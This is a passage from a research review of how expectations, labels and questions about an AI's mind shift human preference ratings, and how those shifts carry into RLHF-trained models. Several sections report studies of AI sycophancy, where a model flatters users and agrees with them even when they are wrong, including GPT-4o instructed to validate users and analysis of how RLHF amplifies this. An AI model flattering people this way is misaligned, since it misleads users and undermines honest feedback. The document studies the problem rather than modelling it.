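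On Chatbot Arena, the best-known of these leaderboards, visitors compare answers from two models and learn the models' names only after voting. The site also filters out conversations that contain a model's name, according to *Chatbot Arena* (2024). A model's reputation therefore cannot directly win it votes, although voters may recognize its style. The experiment is more relevant to the thumbs up or down that people give a chatbot whose name they can see.

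Raters who can't see model names still have expectations of AI in general. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, looked for signs of such expectations in 1,260,967 Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They used only pairs of models whose versions were fixed, such as models with published weights, so any change over time in the verdicts on a pair must come from the voters, their prompts or the website.

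Arena voters can prefer either answer, declare a tie or say that both are bad. For the same pair of unchanged models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that had at least 50 votes in each of 2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

Among people who chose an answer in 2024, the estimated change in the stronger model's share of the votes was zero, with a margin of about two points either way. Over the same months, "both are bad" rose by about 14 points. The stronger model's share fell by as much as nine points in 2023, when there were far fewer votes and fewer models, so the evidence for stability comes from 2024.

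Chen and colleagues explain the difference with a simple model in which each voter has a minimum standard, like the cut-off for calling a tweet hate speech. A voter whose standard rises will reject more pairs outright, but will never choose the worse answer. A higher standard can still change which comparisons end in a choice, and therefore the mix of choices that remains. This would matter in a project like NVIDIA's, which drops an item if any rater finds neither answer valid.

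They considered several other causes. After they adjusted for the language, subject and difficulty of the prompts, the rise was still 1.63 points a month. For easy prompts in English, it was 1.30 points a month. The rise did not occur only when the website's design changed. Votes from the same person at different times also showed a rise, of 1.90 points a month. New voters were harsher too, by 1.25 points for each month later that they arrived, so people apparently came with higher standards.

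These tests make rising standards the most likely explanation, but some doubt remains. The public data identify voters by network address, which several people can share. The data also leave out the prompts, which may have become harder in ways that the adjustments missed. Nobody asked the voters what they expected, so they may have rejected more AI answers because they had learned to spot errors, not because their expectations had changed.

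Voters seem to have changed slowly. Seeing stronger models in one comparison did not make them harsher in the next, which suggests that contrast with the last answer is not the main cause. The models on the site improved so much that a typical one from August 2024 would be expected to score 78% against a typical one from May 2023. Yet voters rejected both answers about as often at the end of that period (20.6%) as at the beginning (19.4%).

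The claim is partly right for leaderboards. Expectations probably affect whether people find AI answers acceptable, even when they do not know the source. But in the 2024 data, this had no visible effect on which of two models won.

### When high expectations raise a rating and when they lower it

High expectations could plausibly raise or lower ratings. In expectation-confirmation theory, which Chen and colleagues review, people's satisfaction depends on how a product compares with what they expected, and disappointment affects satisfaction more than a pleasant surprise does. A flattering description would then lower the rating of an ordinary product. But people who expect something good may also see more good in it, in which case the description would raise the rating.

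Earlier experiments studied this by promising people help from an AI that did not exist. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), participants solved word puzzles with a sham AI. Describing the system favourably raised their expectations and affected some of their ratings of it. They made no fewer errors, yet their expectations fell only slightly after they used the system.

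In a later experiment, Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (*AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do*, 2023) told some people that an AI would make them worse at telling letters apart, and others that it would help. Both groups expected to do well with it, and a follow-up study confirmed that the negative description had not lowered expectations.

In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026), people expected to perform better with a computer mouse when they thought it had AI support. After using it, they performed no better than people who had heard nothing about AI. The two groups also rated the mouse's usability and the effort it required about the same, though the average usability rating was slightly lower among those who thought it had AI support. The researchers suggest that the label had little influence because people already knew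 what a mouse should feel like.

Expectations may last when people cannot easily tell what the system has contributed, which would fit these results. Someone who has finished a word puzzle cannot know how it would have gone without the AI, whereas someone using a mouse can feel at once whether the pointer goes where it should. This explanation comes after the fact, and none of the three studies varied how easy it was to check the system.

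The chatbot tasks allow a rough comparison. After each one, Morabito and colleagues asked whether the model had fallen short of expectations (scored as 1), met them (2) or exceeded them (3). Ratings varied more by task than by how the model was described. Every group's average was between 1.50 and 1.69 for the picture, which participants could compare with the target, and close to 2.3 for the job message. The groups differed significantly only on the letters task, where undersold users averaged 2.37 and oversold users 2.06. The undersold users may have been more pleased partly because most of them had better models.

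That study also suggests that descriptions can lower expectations after all. Participants in Kloft and colleagues' experiment heard only that an unfamiliar system would make them perform worse, while users of the undersold chatbot saw the name of an old model and its scores next to those of better ones. Specific, believable information may lower expectations when a vague warning does not, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

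Preference raters are somewhere between the puzzle solver and the mouse user. They can see whether a text is clear or well organized, so telling them to expect clear writing should have little effect or disappoint them. They often cannot tell whether a long technical answer is correct, so they may take a confusing passage for expertise if they expect a brilliant model and for nonsense if they expect a weak one.

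The wording of the question should also matter. A user told that a model is the best available might rate it very useful but still say it fell short of expectations. If a developer treated both answers as measures of quality, that description would appear to have raised one and lowered the other.

An expectation about both answers could still affect the choice between them if one is harder to check, much as a shared source label could affect that choice. A rater who trusts the model might prefer a long answer with details that nobody has time to verify, while a rater who doesn't might prefer a short answer with only a few claims.

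### Should raters know the model's limits?

Dandekar and colleagues favour giving raters accurate information about what the agent can do. Raters who are told nothing will rely on whatever they have picked up from the news or from a chatbot they use at home. These beliefs will differ, and many will be wrong. Some raters will then disagree about the cliff road only because they have different cars in mind, and no one will be able to tell this from the preference data.

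On this view, raters should use their beliefs about a model's ability when they judge its outputs. A good driving instructor gives different advice to a beginner and an expert, and we wouldn't call that a bias. The rater who knows that a model cannot open web pages and rejects the invented summary also uses the evidence better than one who accepts it.

Raters whose job is to judge the text in front of them arguably shouldn't be told how capable the model is. If they are told that it is weak at mathematics, some will reject a correct proof without reading it closely. A warning could also make raters check more carefully, as an AI label apparently made people look longer at health answers. But a developer can ask raters to check carefully without telling them how good the model is.

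It is also unclear which version of the agent raters should be told about. They watch the car as it drives now, but their preferences will shape a car that may drive much better after training. If they steer it away from the cliff road because it is clumsy now, it may keep avoiding that road even once it can drive there safely. Raters would need to know how capable the agent will be at the end of training, which the developer does not know either.

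Preference data also often stay in use after the models that wrote the answers have been replaced. For example, any developer can train a new model on NVIDIA's published comparisons. A rater's belief about how capable the original model was may be accurate for that model but wrong for the new one. Choices based on the text alone, such as preferring the clearer explanation, should carry over better.

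If a short description can change raters' preferences, a developer can manipulate raters by writing one that produces the preferences it wants. Dandekar and colleagues distinguish this from truthful calibration, which brings raters' beliefs closer to the facts. A developer who wants a cautious car is clearly manipulating raters if it tells them that a safe car is dangerous. Showing them only real footage of the car's worst moments is harder to classify, because the clips would be real but would give a false overall impression.

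As with source labels, whether raters need this information depends largely on the question. They need to know what an agent can do if the form asks which of two plans the agent should carry out, but not if it asks which of two finished explanations is clearer. Many forms ask only which response is better, and raters may interpret that as either kind of question.

The kind of information also matters. Telling raters "This model cannot open web pages" lets them catch a particular false claim but has no bearing on the quality of a poem. A reasoning score of 4 out of 4 doesn't help them find mistakes, but it applies to every answer the model gives. Morabito and colleagues showed participants similar scores, and the participants' expectations differed accordingly before they had read any answers.

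## Questions and statements about the AI's mind and motives

Raters have to think about an AI's mind to answer a question such as "Do you think this AI can feel happy?", and they may still be thinking about it when they judge the next output. This can happen even though the question, unlike a reasoning score, gives them no information about the model. Their answer is a mind attribution, a judgment that an AI has or lacks mental capacities such as reasoning, feeling or consciousness.

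Three claims about mind attribution are easy to confuse. The first is that a question or statement can change how much of a mind people see in an AI. The second is that people who see more of a mind in an AI trust it more. The third is that asking about an AI's mind changes which outputs people prefer. The third claim matters most for preference data but has the least evidence.

### Intelligence and experience

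People tend to judge minds along two dimensions, intelligence and experience. Intelligence, which many psychologists call agency, includes reasoning, planning and remembering. Experience is the capacity to feel things such as pleasure, fear or pain. Oudah, Makovi and colleagues (2024) explain in *Perception of experience influences altruism and perception of agency influences trust* that people usually credit adults with plenty of both, and machines with some agency but almost no experience.

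Researchers identify dimensions such as intelligence and experience by asking people to rate many capacities and checking which ratings rise and fall together. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) had people rate ChatGPT from 1 to 100 on 20 capacities. These two dimensions accounted for 64% of the variation in the ratings. Intelligence averaged 59 and experience 12. Other studies find one dimension or three, depending partly on which capacities they include.

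Asking raters whether an AI can feel or reason could change what they look for in its answers. Suppose a user writes that their dog has died. One answer says "I feel your pain" and offers comfort, while the other explains how to arrange a cremation. A rater who has just said that AI cannot feel anything may find the first answer fake, while one who has just said that it can may find it kind. A question about reasoning might instead lead both raters to check whether the advice makes sense.

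Without the question, the two raters might not have thought about the AI's feelings at all. *On the relationship between mind perception and social support of chatbots* describes how people can automatically respond to a chatbot as if it had a mind, even though they say on reflection that it doesn't. Asking raters directly about the AI's feelings prompts that reflection.

Because raters supply their own answers, the same question could move some towards the comforting answer and others away from it. The overall result might then stay the same even though many individual choices had changed.

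### Mind ratings before and after taking advice

Colombatto and colleagues' experiment comes close to testing question order. Their 410 American participants rated ChatGPT's mind and did an advice task, in random order. In the advice task, they answered 40 questions such as whether Colombia or Germany has more people, saw ChatGPT's supposed choice and decided whether to change their own. The advice actually came from people who had taken the quiz earlier. It was right 62% of the time, about as often as the participants were without help. When the advice differed from their answer, they switched 58% of the time.

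The table shows how the order of the tasks affected the mind ratings.

| Rating of ChatGPT (1–100) | Mind ratings first (201 people) | Advice task first (209 people) | p | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | 18.71 | 24.18 | 0.045 | 0.76 |
| Intelligence | 58.46 | 60.28 | 0.463 | 0.14 |
| Experience | 10.89 | 13.55 | 0.157 | 0.29 |

The Bayes factor here compares how well the data fit a difference between the groups with how well they fit no difference. A value above 1 favours a difference. For consciousness, the p-value is just below the usual threshold of 0.05, but the Bayes factor slightly favours no difference. The researchers also had not planned this comparison in advance, so the result is weak evidence that taking advice made ChatGPT seem more conscious. For intelligence, the data fit no difference about seven times better than a difference.

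Colombatto and colleagues' participants rated ChatGPT as less conscious than respondents to a survey had a year earlier (21.51, compared with 25.56). The earlier survey had no advice task, so the researchers checked whether it mattered if participants rated ChatGPT before or after the task. The task does not explain the drop, since the participants who rated ChatGPT before seeing any advice gave the lowest ratings.

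For preference data, it would be more useful to know the reverse, whether rating ChatGPT's mind first changed how often people took its advice. The article does not report this comparison, but anyone could run it, because the order was random and the researchers have published their raw data. Advice-taking varied so much from person to person that, by a rough calculation, the comparison would be likely to detect only a difference of about 10 percentage points or more.

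The article reports that people took ChatGPT's advice about 3 percentage points more often for every 10 points higher they rated its intelligence. People who attributed more capacity for experience to it took its advice less often. The evidence for the second association is less consistent. Its p-value was 0.042 in the main analysis, but a Bayesian analysis supported it much more strongly.

People who rated ChatGPT as more conscious tended to take its advice slightly less (correlation −0.10), and the data are strong evidence against a positive correlation. Yet they also said they trusted its advice more in general (correlation 0.25). Asking raters how much they trust a model is therefore a poor substitute for observing how they use its answers.

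None of this shows that people take ChatGPT's advice because they think it is intelligent. Getting good results from ChatGPT may lead people both to think it is intelligent and to take its advice.

Oudah and colleagues provide causal evidence that describing a robot's mind changes how people treat it, though they measured money rather than ratings. They gave 150 people a brief description saying that a robot could or could not feel pain, and that it could or could not plan actions and control itself. The participants then played two games with the robot. In one, they chose how much money to give it, and they gave more when they had read that it could feel pain. In the other, the researchers tripled whatever participants sent, and the robot decided how much to return. Participants sent more when they had read that it could plan.

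### Machines, tools and companions

Longer descriptions can also change which mental capacities people attribute to real AI models. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) divided 470 participants into four groups. Three groups each watched a different video, lasting up to five minutes, that presented language models as machines, as tools or as companions. The fourth group watched no video. All participants then rated how far language models possess each of 40 mental capacities, on a scale from 1 to 7.

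The companion video raised ratings of cognitive capacities (5.00, compared with 4.47 in the other groups) and emotional capacities (2.15, compared with 1.62), but barely changed ratings of bodily capacities. The effect remained when the researchers left out the five capacities the video mentioned, so people were not just repeating what they had heard. It appeared again nine months later in a second study with 604 people.

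Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 2,702 people for *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*. Their written descriptions presented an imaginary assistant called Corion as autonomous (able to set its own goals and act independently), sentient (able to sense and feel), both or neither.

Describing Corion as having either autonomy or sentience made people infer the other. When the text covered only autonomy, describing Corion as autonomous instead of non-autonomous raised its perceived sentience by about 30 points out of 100. When the text covered only sentience, describing Corion as sentient raised its perceived autonomy by about 37 points. These effects were much smaller in the two later experiments, where the text said whether Corion had each capacity. A question that mentions only reasoning might likewise make raters think about feelings,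 although Pauketat and colleagues tested statements, not questions.

Both descriptions made people more inclined to say that AIs deserve moral consideration. The description of autonomy also consistently made AI seem more harmful, while the description of sentience did so in only one of three experiments. But participants always rated Corion's mind before they answered the questions about morality and harm, which may have strengthened the effects by making them dwell on what they had just read. Testing this would have required a group that skipped the ratings.

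### More mind does not always mean more trust

In the first video study, people who watched the companion video trusted the outputs of language models less (4.31 out of 7) than those who watched the tool video (4.77), and no group trusted them less than the companion group did. We might have expected the opposite if companion videos make people see more intelligence in AI and people who see more intelligence follow its advice more. But the companion video also made AI seem more emotional, and in Colombatto and colleagues' data, people who saw AI as more emotional tended to take less of its advice. This may explain the lower trust, but Chen and colleagues did not test it.

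Their second study measured how people used AI answers. Participants answered eight difficult factual questions, such as whether gorillas have twice as many hairs per square inch as humans, after reading a response from a fictitious language model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half of its responses contained contradictions.

The videos had no detectable effect on how often people agreed with Theta (agreement ranged from 74.4% for tool to 76.6% for companion). As in the advice experiment, participants who saw more cognitive capacity in language models agreed more often, while seeing more emotional capacity had no detectable link with agreement.

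The link was also weak. Each extra point on the seven-point cognitive capacity scale was associated with about 18% higher odds of agreement. Even if this link were causal, the half-point rise from the companion video would increase agreement by only about 1.5 percentage points, a difference the study was too small to detect.

People who had watched the machine video agreed with Theta's self-contradictory responses 57% of the time, compared with 62% across all groups, but they agreed with its consistent responses about as often as everyone else. The video explained how language models produce text, and it may have made viewers more alert to faults visible in the responses themselves. Like the closer reading that an AI label may prompt, this alertness could change which of two outputs a person chooses.

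The study excluded people who used language models more than twice a week or had a background in computer science, so its participants did not resemble experienced raters. Someone who reads AI answers all day probably has firmer views about what the models are, and a five-minute video might change those views less.

### Caring and manipulative motives

Statements about an AI's motives go further than statements about its mind because they suggest whether it intends to help or harm the user. In an early experiment, *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness* (2023), Pataranutaporn, Liu, Finn and colleagues told each of 310 participants either that a mental-health chatbot had no motives, that it cared about them or that it intended to manipulate them. The participants then talked to it for about 30 minutes. About half used a chatbot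 based on GPT-3, and the rest used a version of ELIZA, a simple rule-based program from the 1960s.

According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, 88% of people in the caring group believed the description they heard, but fewer than half of those in the manipulative group did. The table gives the GPT-3 chatbot's average ratings, on a scale of 1 to 7, from the supplement to *Influencing human–AI interaction*.

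| Motive people were told about | Trustworthy | Effective at mental-health advice | Generally helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.59 | 3.65 | 4.24 |
| Manipulative | 3.81 | 3.58 | 4.50 |
| Caring | 5.13 | 4.52 | 4.96 |

The statements clearly affected trust (p = 0.0005). The caring description also raised ratings of the advice, but the manipulative description barely changed them. Differences in general helpfulness, the rating closest to what preference raters usually give, could easily be due to chance (p = 0.13).

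Ratings of ELIZA hardly changed with what people had heard about it. All three groups found it repetitive and often nonsensical, and rated its trustworthiness about 2 out of 7. This fits the idea from survey research that earlier information matters less when faults are obvious.

In the GPT-3 study, people who believed the chatbot cared wrote to it more positively, and it replied more positively. The groups read different outputs from the same model, so some of the difference in their ratings may reflect better conversations. A project in which raters chat with a model before judging it could have the same problem. This does not arise when every rater sees the same pre-written answers, because a statement about motives can then change only how raters read them.

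The differences are much larger when participants are grouped by the motives they reported perceiving. Trust averaged 5.17 among those who thought the chatbot was caring and 2.38 among those who thought it was manipulative. But people reported these beliefs after the conversation, so a bad conversation could have convinced someone that the chatbot was manipulative. Only the differences between the randomly assigned groups show the effect of the statement.

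### Warnings about flattery

A more recent experiment tested a true warning. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to flatter and agree with users even when the users are wrong. The researchers had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable.

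One group saw no label above the chat, and a second saw "This chatbot is AI, not human". A third group read that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The last group read the same warning and was also told that this harms people's relationships and well-being.

Telling people only that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. Both warnings about sycophancy slightly reduced trust, perceived objectivity and willingness to use the chatbot again, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations.

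Participants also rated the quality of the responses, which brings the experiment closer to preference data than most studies of trust. Only the strongest warning lowered this rating, by 0.14 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, someone who saw the warning would give a higher rating than someone who saw no label about 46% of the time, instead of 50%. The paper gives a p-value of 0.002, but with about 650 people in each group it should be nearer 0.01. Since the researchers tested three labels on several measures, the effect on quality ratings needs replicating.

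The title's claim that warnings do not reduce the AI's influence is stronger than the evidence. People who saw either warning were slightly less convinced that they had been in the right, by 0.08 or 0.09 standard deviations, though neither difference was statistically significant. The researchers had decided in advance that they would conclude a warning made no meaningful difference only if the data ruled out an improvement of 0.15 standard deviations. The margin of error on this measure extends to about 0.2 for both warnings, so the data did not meet that standard. The warnings may have reduced the chatbot's influence about as much as they reduced trust in it.

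Such a warning might make raters harsher on every answer, or it might teach them to spot flattery. Only the second effect would help a frank answer beat a flattering one. This experiment cannot show which happened, because everyone talked to the same sycophantic chatbot. The warnings did not change how understood and validated people felt, which is a reason to doubt that they made flattery less appealing.

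### Would a question about the mind change a preference?

No known study directly tests whether asking people about an AI's mind changes which of two outputs they prefer. The closest is Chen and colleagues' second study, which randomly varied whether participants answered ten questions about the minds of language models before or after working through Theta's responses. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how well each response justified its answer.

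As in the advice experiment, the published comparison measures how working through the AI's responses affects ratings of its mind. Working through Theta's responses lowered ratings of its cognitive capacities among people who had watched the companion video (from 5.83 to 5.41) or the tool video (from 5.33 to 4.79), but there was no clear difference across all the groups together. The paper does not report whether people who answered the mind questions first rated Theta's justifications differently. That comparison would help show whether such questions affect scores for single answers, though not whether they affect choices between two answers.

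An experiment on raters' choices could give everyone the same pairs of pre-written answers, with no model names and the sides shuffled. Before starting, raters would be randomly split into groups. One group would answer a few questions about whether AI can reason and plan, another about whether it can feel, and a third would answer equally long questions about something unrelated, such as their computer screen. Adding a group that reads "This AI cannot feel" would show whether asking raters about an AI's mind affects their choices differently from telling them about it.

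The pairs should include some where the questions could plausibly affect the ratings, such as a comforting reply and a practical one, or a careful argument and a fluent one with a gap in it. Other pairs, such as two translations of the same sentence, would serve as a check, because a question about feelings should have little effect on how raters judge them.

If the questions push raters in opposite directions, researchers can detect this only if they know each rater's view beforehand. Asking the comparison group at the end of the session would not be enough, because reading the answers might have changed their minds. A separate survey several weeks earlier would be better, though it could still influence raters somewhat.

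The experiment would not need to be very large. An 80% chance of detecting a shift from 50% to 55% in the share choosing the comforting reply requires about 1,570 independent choices in each group. If each rater judged 20 such pairs and each rater's choices were slightly correlated (0.05), about 150 raters per group would be enough. Detecting opposite shifts among people with different views would take more raters, especially since 43% of Colombatto and colleagues' participants gave ChatGPT the lowest possible rating for consciousness, and most of the people who think AI can feel would have to come from a smaller group.

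## When a shifted rating changes the trained model

How a context effect changes the trained model depends on whether it favours one answer in a pair over the other, and whether it consistently favours the same kind of answer. An effect that shifts every rating in a dataset can leave the model almost unchanged, and one that shifts a few choices can reverse what the model learns. Adding a term for context to the Bradley–Terry formula shows why.

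### Adding context to the formula

Suppose that what a rater read or answered beforehand adds cA to the appeal of answer A and cB to the appeal of answer B. The formula becomes

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[(rA − rB) + (cA − cB)]))

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, use a similar formula for raters strained by distressing material. An answer's reward depends on the rater's state, and the reward model learns from the average of choices made in different states. They present this as a hypothesis, without data from raters. The numbers in the examples below are also illustrative, not measured.

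The reward model has no input for context, so whatever remains of cA − cB ends up in the reward.

A bias that raises both answers equally doesn't change how often raters choose each one. For example, a flattering description of the model might add 0.5 to both answers, so cA − cB is zero. If A's reward is 1.2 and B's is 0.8, 60 raters in 100 still choose A.

When a flattering description of an AI system raises ratings, the increase stays in the scores. Suppose raters would normally give response A 3.8 out of 5 and response B 3.6, and the description adds half a point. If raters read it before scoring either response, the scores become 4.3 and 4.1, and A still wins. But if the project introduces the description after raters have scored A and before they score B, A gets 3.8 and B gets 4.1. A developer who turns these scores into preference data will then record B as the winner, even though raters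 would normally score A higher.

Even when raters compare two answers directly, a shift in ratings cancels out only if it is the same for both answers. It may differ between them if a warning makes raters read more closely.

### Where a label lands

Suppose the label "AI-generated" lowers an answer's score by 0.8, only one answer in each pair has the label, and A is actually better than B by 0.4. The table shows what a reward model would learn from a very large number of ratings.

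| Where the label goes | Raters choosing A | Learned gap between A and B |
|---|---|---|
| No label | 60% | 0.40 |
| On A or B at random | 58% | 0.34 |
| Always on B | 77% | 1.20 |
| Always on A | 40% | −0.40 |

When the label is placed at random, half the raters see it on B, and 77% of them choose A. The other half see it on A, and 40% of them choose A. Overall, about 58% of raters choose A, which corresponds to a gap of 0.34.

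Random labels shrink the gap but cannot reverse it, however strong they are. A label that lowered an answer's score by 3 would shrink the gap to 0.07. The better answer would still win slightly more than half the time, but the project would need far more ratings to tell which answer was better.

In this example, the ranking reverses and B comes out ahead once the label falls on A in more than about 73% of the ratings. This could easily happen with true labels, because if the AI answers in a collection are usually better, the label will usually fall on the better answer.

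The reward model is trained on the text of the answers, without their source labels. If raters mark down answers labelled as AI, and AI answers tend to have bullet points while human answers don't, the model will learn to give bullet points a lower reward in every answer, labelled or not. This doesn't happen when labels are assigned at random, because they then don't correlate with any feature of the text.

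### When a question changes the weights

An earlier question may change which answer a rater prefers by changing how much each quality counts, even if it doesn't favour either answer directly. Suppose answer A scores 3 for helpfulness and 1 for accuracy, while B scores 1 for helpfulness and 2.5 for accuracy. A rater who weights the two qualities equally values A at 2.0 and B at 1.75. After a question about accuracy, the same rater might give helpfulness a weight of 0.3 and accuracy 0.7, which lowers A to 1.6 and raises B to 2.05.

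If these values are used as rewards, the share of raters choosing A falls from 56% to 39%. The ranking reverses once the weight on helpfulness drops below about 0.43, so a fairly modest change in the weights is enough when each answer is better on one quality. If A were better on both, no change in the weights could reverse the ranking.

Hiding the source does not remove the question's effect on ratings, because that effect does not depend on who wrote the answers. Comparing the answers directly does not remove it either, because the question affects both ratings but benefits the accurate answer more.

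Alternating the order of the questions helps only partly. Suppose half the raters answer a question about helpfulness first and give helpfulness a weight of 0.7, while the other half answer a question about accuracy first and give helpfulness a weight of 0.3. About 56% of all raters would choose A, much as they would with equal weights. But people might not weight the two equally if they were asked neither question. If they would give helpfulness a weight of 0.4, they would value B slightly more than A (1.9 to 1.8), yet most raters in the alternating design would still choose A.

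Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a rater but is missing from the reward model's input. They prove that a reward model trained on comparisons ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability that an answer beats the others. A model trained on scores ranks them by average score instead.

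Pairwise comparisons and average scores can favor different answers. Suppose 60% of raters use a form that leads them to score A at 4 and B at 3.5, while the other 40% use one that leads them to score A at 1.5 and B at 4.5. If raters always choose the answer they would score higher, A wins 60% of the comparisons, but B has the higher average score, 3.9 to 3.0. Comparisons protect against a shift that affects both answers equally, but they discard how strongly each group preferred its choice.

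### From a few points to a different model

A small shift among raters can become a large one in the model. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give an example in which a fifth of the ratings come from raters who have become 15 percentage points more likely to choose a certain kind of answer, which is a rise of 3 points across all ratings. If the choice would otherwise have been even, 53% of ratings now favor that kind of answer, and the reward model learns a reward gap of about 0.12.

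The effect of shifted ratings on the language model depends on the penalty for moving away from its starting version. In the ideal solution to the training problem, a reward gap of d multiplies the odds of one answer over the other by exp(d/k), where k is the strength of the penalty. Suppose half of a model's answers open with a caveat, and the shifted ratings give those answers an extra 0.12 in reward. With k = 1, the model would open with a caveat 53% of the time, matching the raters' choices. With k = 0.1, it would do so 77% of the time.

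The 77% figure is only an illustration, because rewards and penalties have no common scale across projects and real training doesn't reach the ideal solution. But the example shows how optimization can exaggerate a slight preference in the ratings.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens. Let p be the share of the starting model's answers that have some feature, such as agreeing with a user's false belief. For light optimization, training changes that share by approximately

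p(1 − p) × (difference in average reward) / k

The reward gap is the difference in reward between answers with the feature and answers without it. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when half of the model's answers have the feature, so the raters' bias has little effect on a model that already gives nearly the same kind of answer every time. For example, if only 1% of the starting model's answers opened with a caveat, the same reward gap and the same penalty of 0.1 would raise the share to about 3%.

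Under heavier optimization, a few answers with extremely high rewards can dominate, so a feature can spread even if answers that have it receive lower rewards on average. Shapira and colleagues also tested their account by adding biases to preference data in several ways, and the resulting tilt in reward predicted which way the model's behaviour moved. Those biases favoured agreement with the user, so the experiments support the claim that a biased reward can change the model, but they did not measure how often an earlier question biases the reward.

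Unlike the limit that Dandekar and colleagues proved for mistaken beliefs about ability, the algebra gives a direction of change. It also shows why hiring more people from the same pool may add little. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that if 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and judgments within a group have a correlation of 0.1, their ratings are only as informative as about 48 independent ones. The correlation does not change the average shift but makes it harder to measure.

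### Biased compared with what?

Calling weights of 0.3 and 0.7 a distortion assumes that the rater had other weights before anyone asked about accuracy. RLHF usually relies on the same assumption. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that it is often wrong. Some raters have settled preferences, some construct a preference when asked, from whatever considerations come to mind, and some have no preference and answer because the task requires it.

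Someone with a settled preference should give the same item roughly the same rating each time. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in PRISM where a person gave the same answer to the same prompt scores that differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person scored a routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced one time and evasive the other.

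The researchers judged from the content that 25 of these 44 cases showed no real preference and 14 showed a constructed one, because two scores alone don't show what a rater was thinking. They selected the cases for being inconsistent, so the sample cannot show how common such behaviour is. Separately, the typical PRISM rater gave conflicting scores on 56% of similar pairs, but that figure appears to include different answers to similar prompts, which a perfectly consistent person might score differently.

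In their other dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI would be, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues consider three pairs of these requests equivalent except for their wording. Ratings within these pairs differed by 15 points or less in 71% of cases, which suggests most people had a fairly stable view. They differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases.

Instability and bias are different problems, as two of the pairs show. For two requests about finding weaknesses in an app, 22% of raters changed their score by more than 30 points, but the averages were 48.2 and 49.3 because the individual changes cancelled out. For two requests about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, 24% changed by that much, but the changes didn't cancel out, and the averages were 79.6 and 64.7. The reactor gap may not be bias, since one researcher judged which requests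 were equivalent and someone could reasonably think that "ignoring alarms" makes a request worse.

The paper's main result is that filtering out inconsistent raters reverses the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and raises average harm ratings. To measure inconsistency, the researchers grouped prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and compared how much each person's ratings varied within a theme with how much they varied across random sets of prompts. The more consistent half of raters gave harm ratings that were 13.2 points higher on average than those of the other half. The paper presents this gap as the effect of filtering, but removing the inconsistent half would raise the overall average by only about half as much.

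For the majority verdicts, they repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt. Drawing only from the consistent half of raters, instead of from everyone, changed the verdict for 17 of the 150 PluriHarms prompts, or about 11%. Drawing only from the inconsistent half changed it for 11 prompts. The published figure may come from adding the two comparisons, which gives 28 prompts, or 18.7%.

It is also doubtful that the measure captures inconsistency. Requests on the same theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are, so a rater who carefully separates mild ones from serious ones will give more varied ratings than one who condemns them all. The analysis shows that the choice of raters affects the verdicts, but not that the remaining ratings are more genuine. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

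They also ran a small survey in which 15 people rated two pairs of differently worded but supposedly equivalent requests. The average rating shifted by 17.7 points between wordings, and the shift was statistically significant for one pair (p = 0.025) but not the other. Yet only two participants (about 13%) reportedly changed any rating by 15 points or more. These figures are very hard to reconcile, because two people could hardly move the average of 15 so far. The researchers say they did not design the survey as a controlled experiment, and it adds little to the evidence from PluriHarms.

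If raters construct their preferences, a form without the earlier question is also a context that shapes their answers, so removing the question does not reveal a truer preference. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a person who chooses A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and that training on it can be defensible. On that view, always asking about accuracy first is a problem because it samples only one of the contexts in which people might judge the answer. A better sample would resemble the conditions in which people use the model, where few answer a question about accuracy before reading a reply.

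The right comparison also depends on the raters' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes between raters who extend the developer's judgment, raters who provide evidence, and raters who have authority of their own. It places InstructGPT's raters in the first group, partly because OpenAI screened applicants by how often they agreed with its researchers, with 75% agreement as a soft cut-off. If a developer wants raters to apply its standards, and those standards put accuracy first, a question that makes raters give accuracy more weight improves the data.

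If raters are meant to provide evidence of which answers help people, an earlier question is useful when it draws their attention to errors that would later cause trouble. The hardest case is when raters are supposed to decide for themselves how a model should behave, because each order of questions may lead them to a different decision, and they could sincerely stand behind either one.

### Reward functions learned under different rating conditions

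Researchers can avoid this difficulty by giving raters a standard before the experiment begins. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) taught people the scoring rules of a simple driving game. Players lost a point for each move, gained one for each coin, and gained 50 for reaching the destination. The participants then compared short stretches of driving, and the researchers trained reward functions on the participants' choices.

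Two sensible ways to compare such stretches are to add up the points earned and to measure regret, which is how far the driver's decisions fell short of the best ones available. A car that collects a coin while heading away from its destination scores well on points but has high regret.

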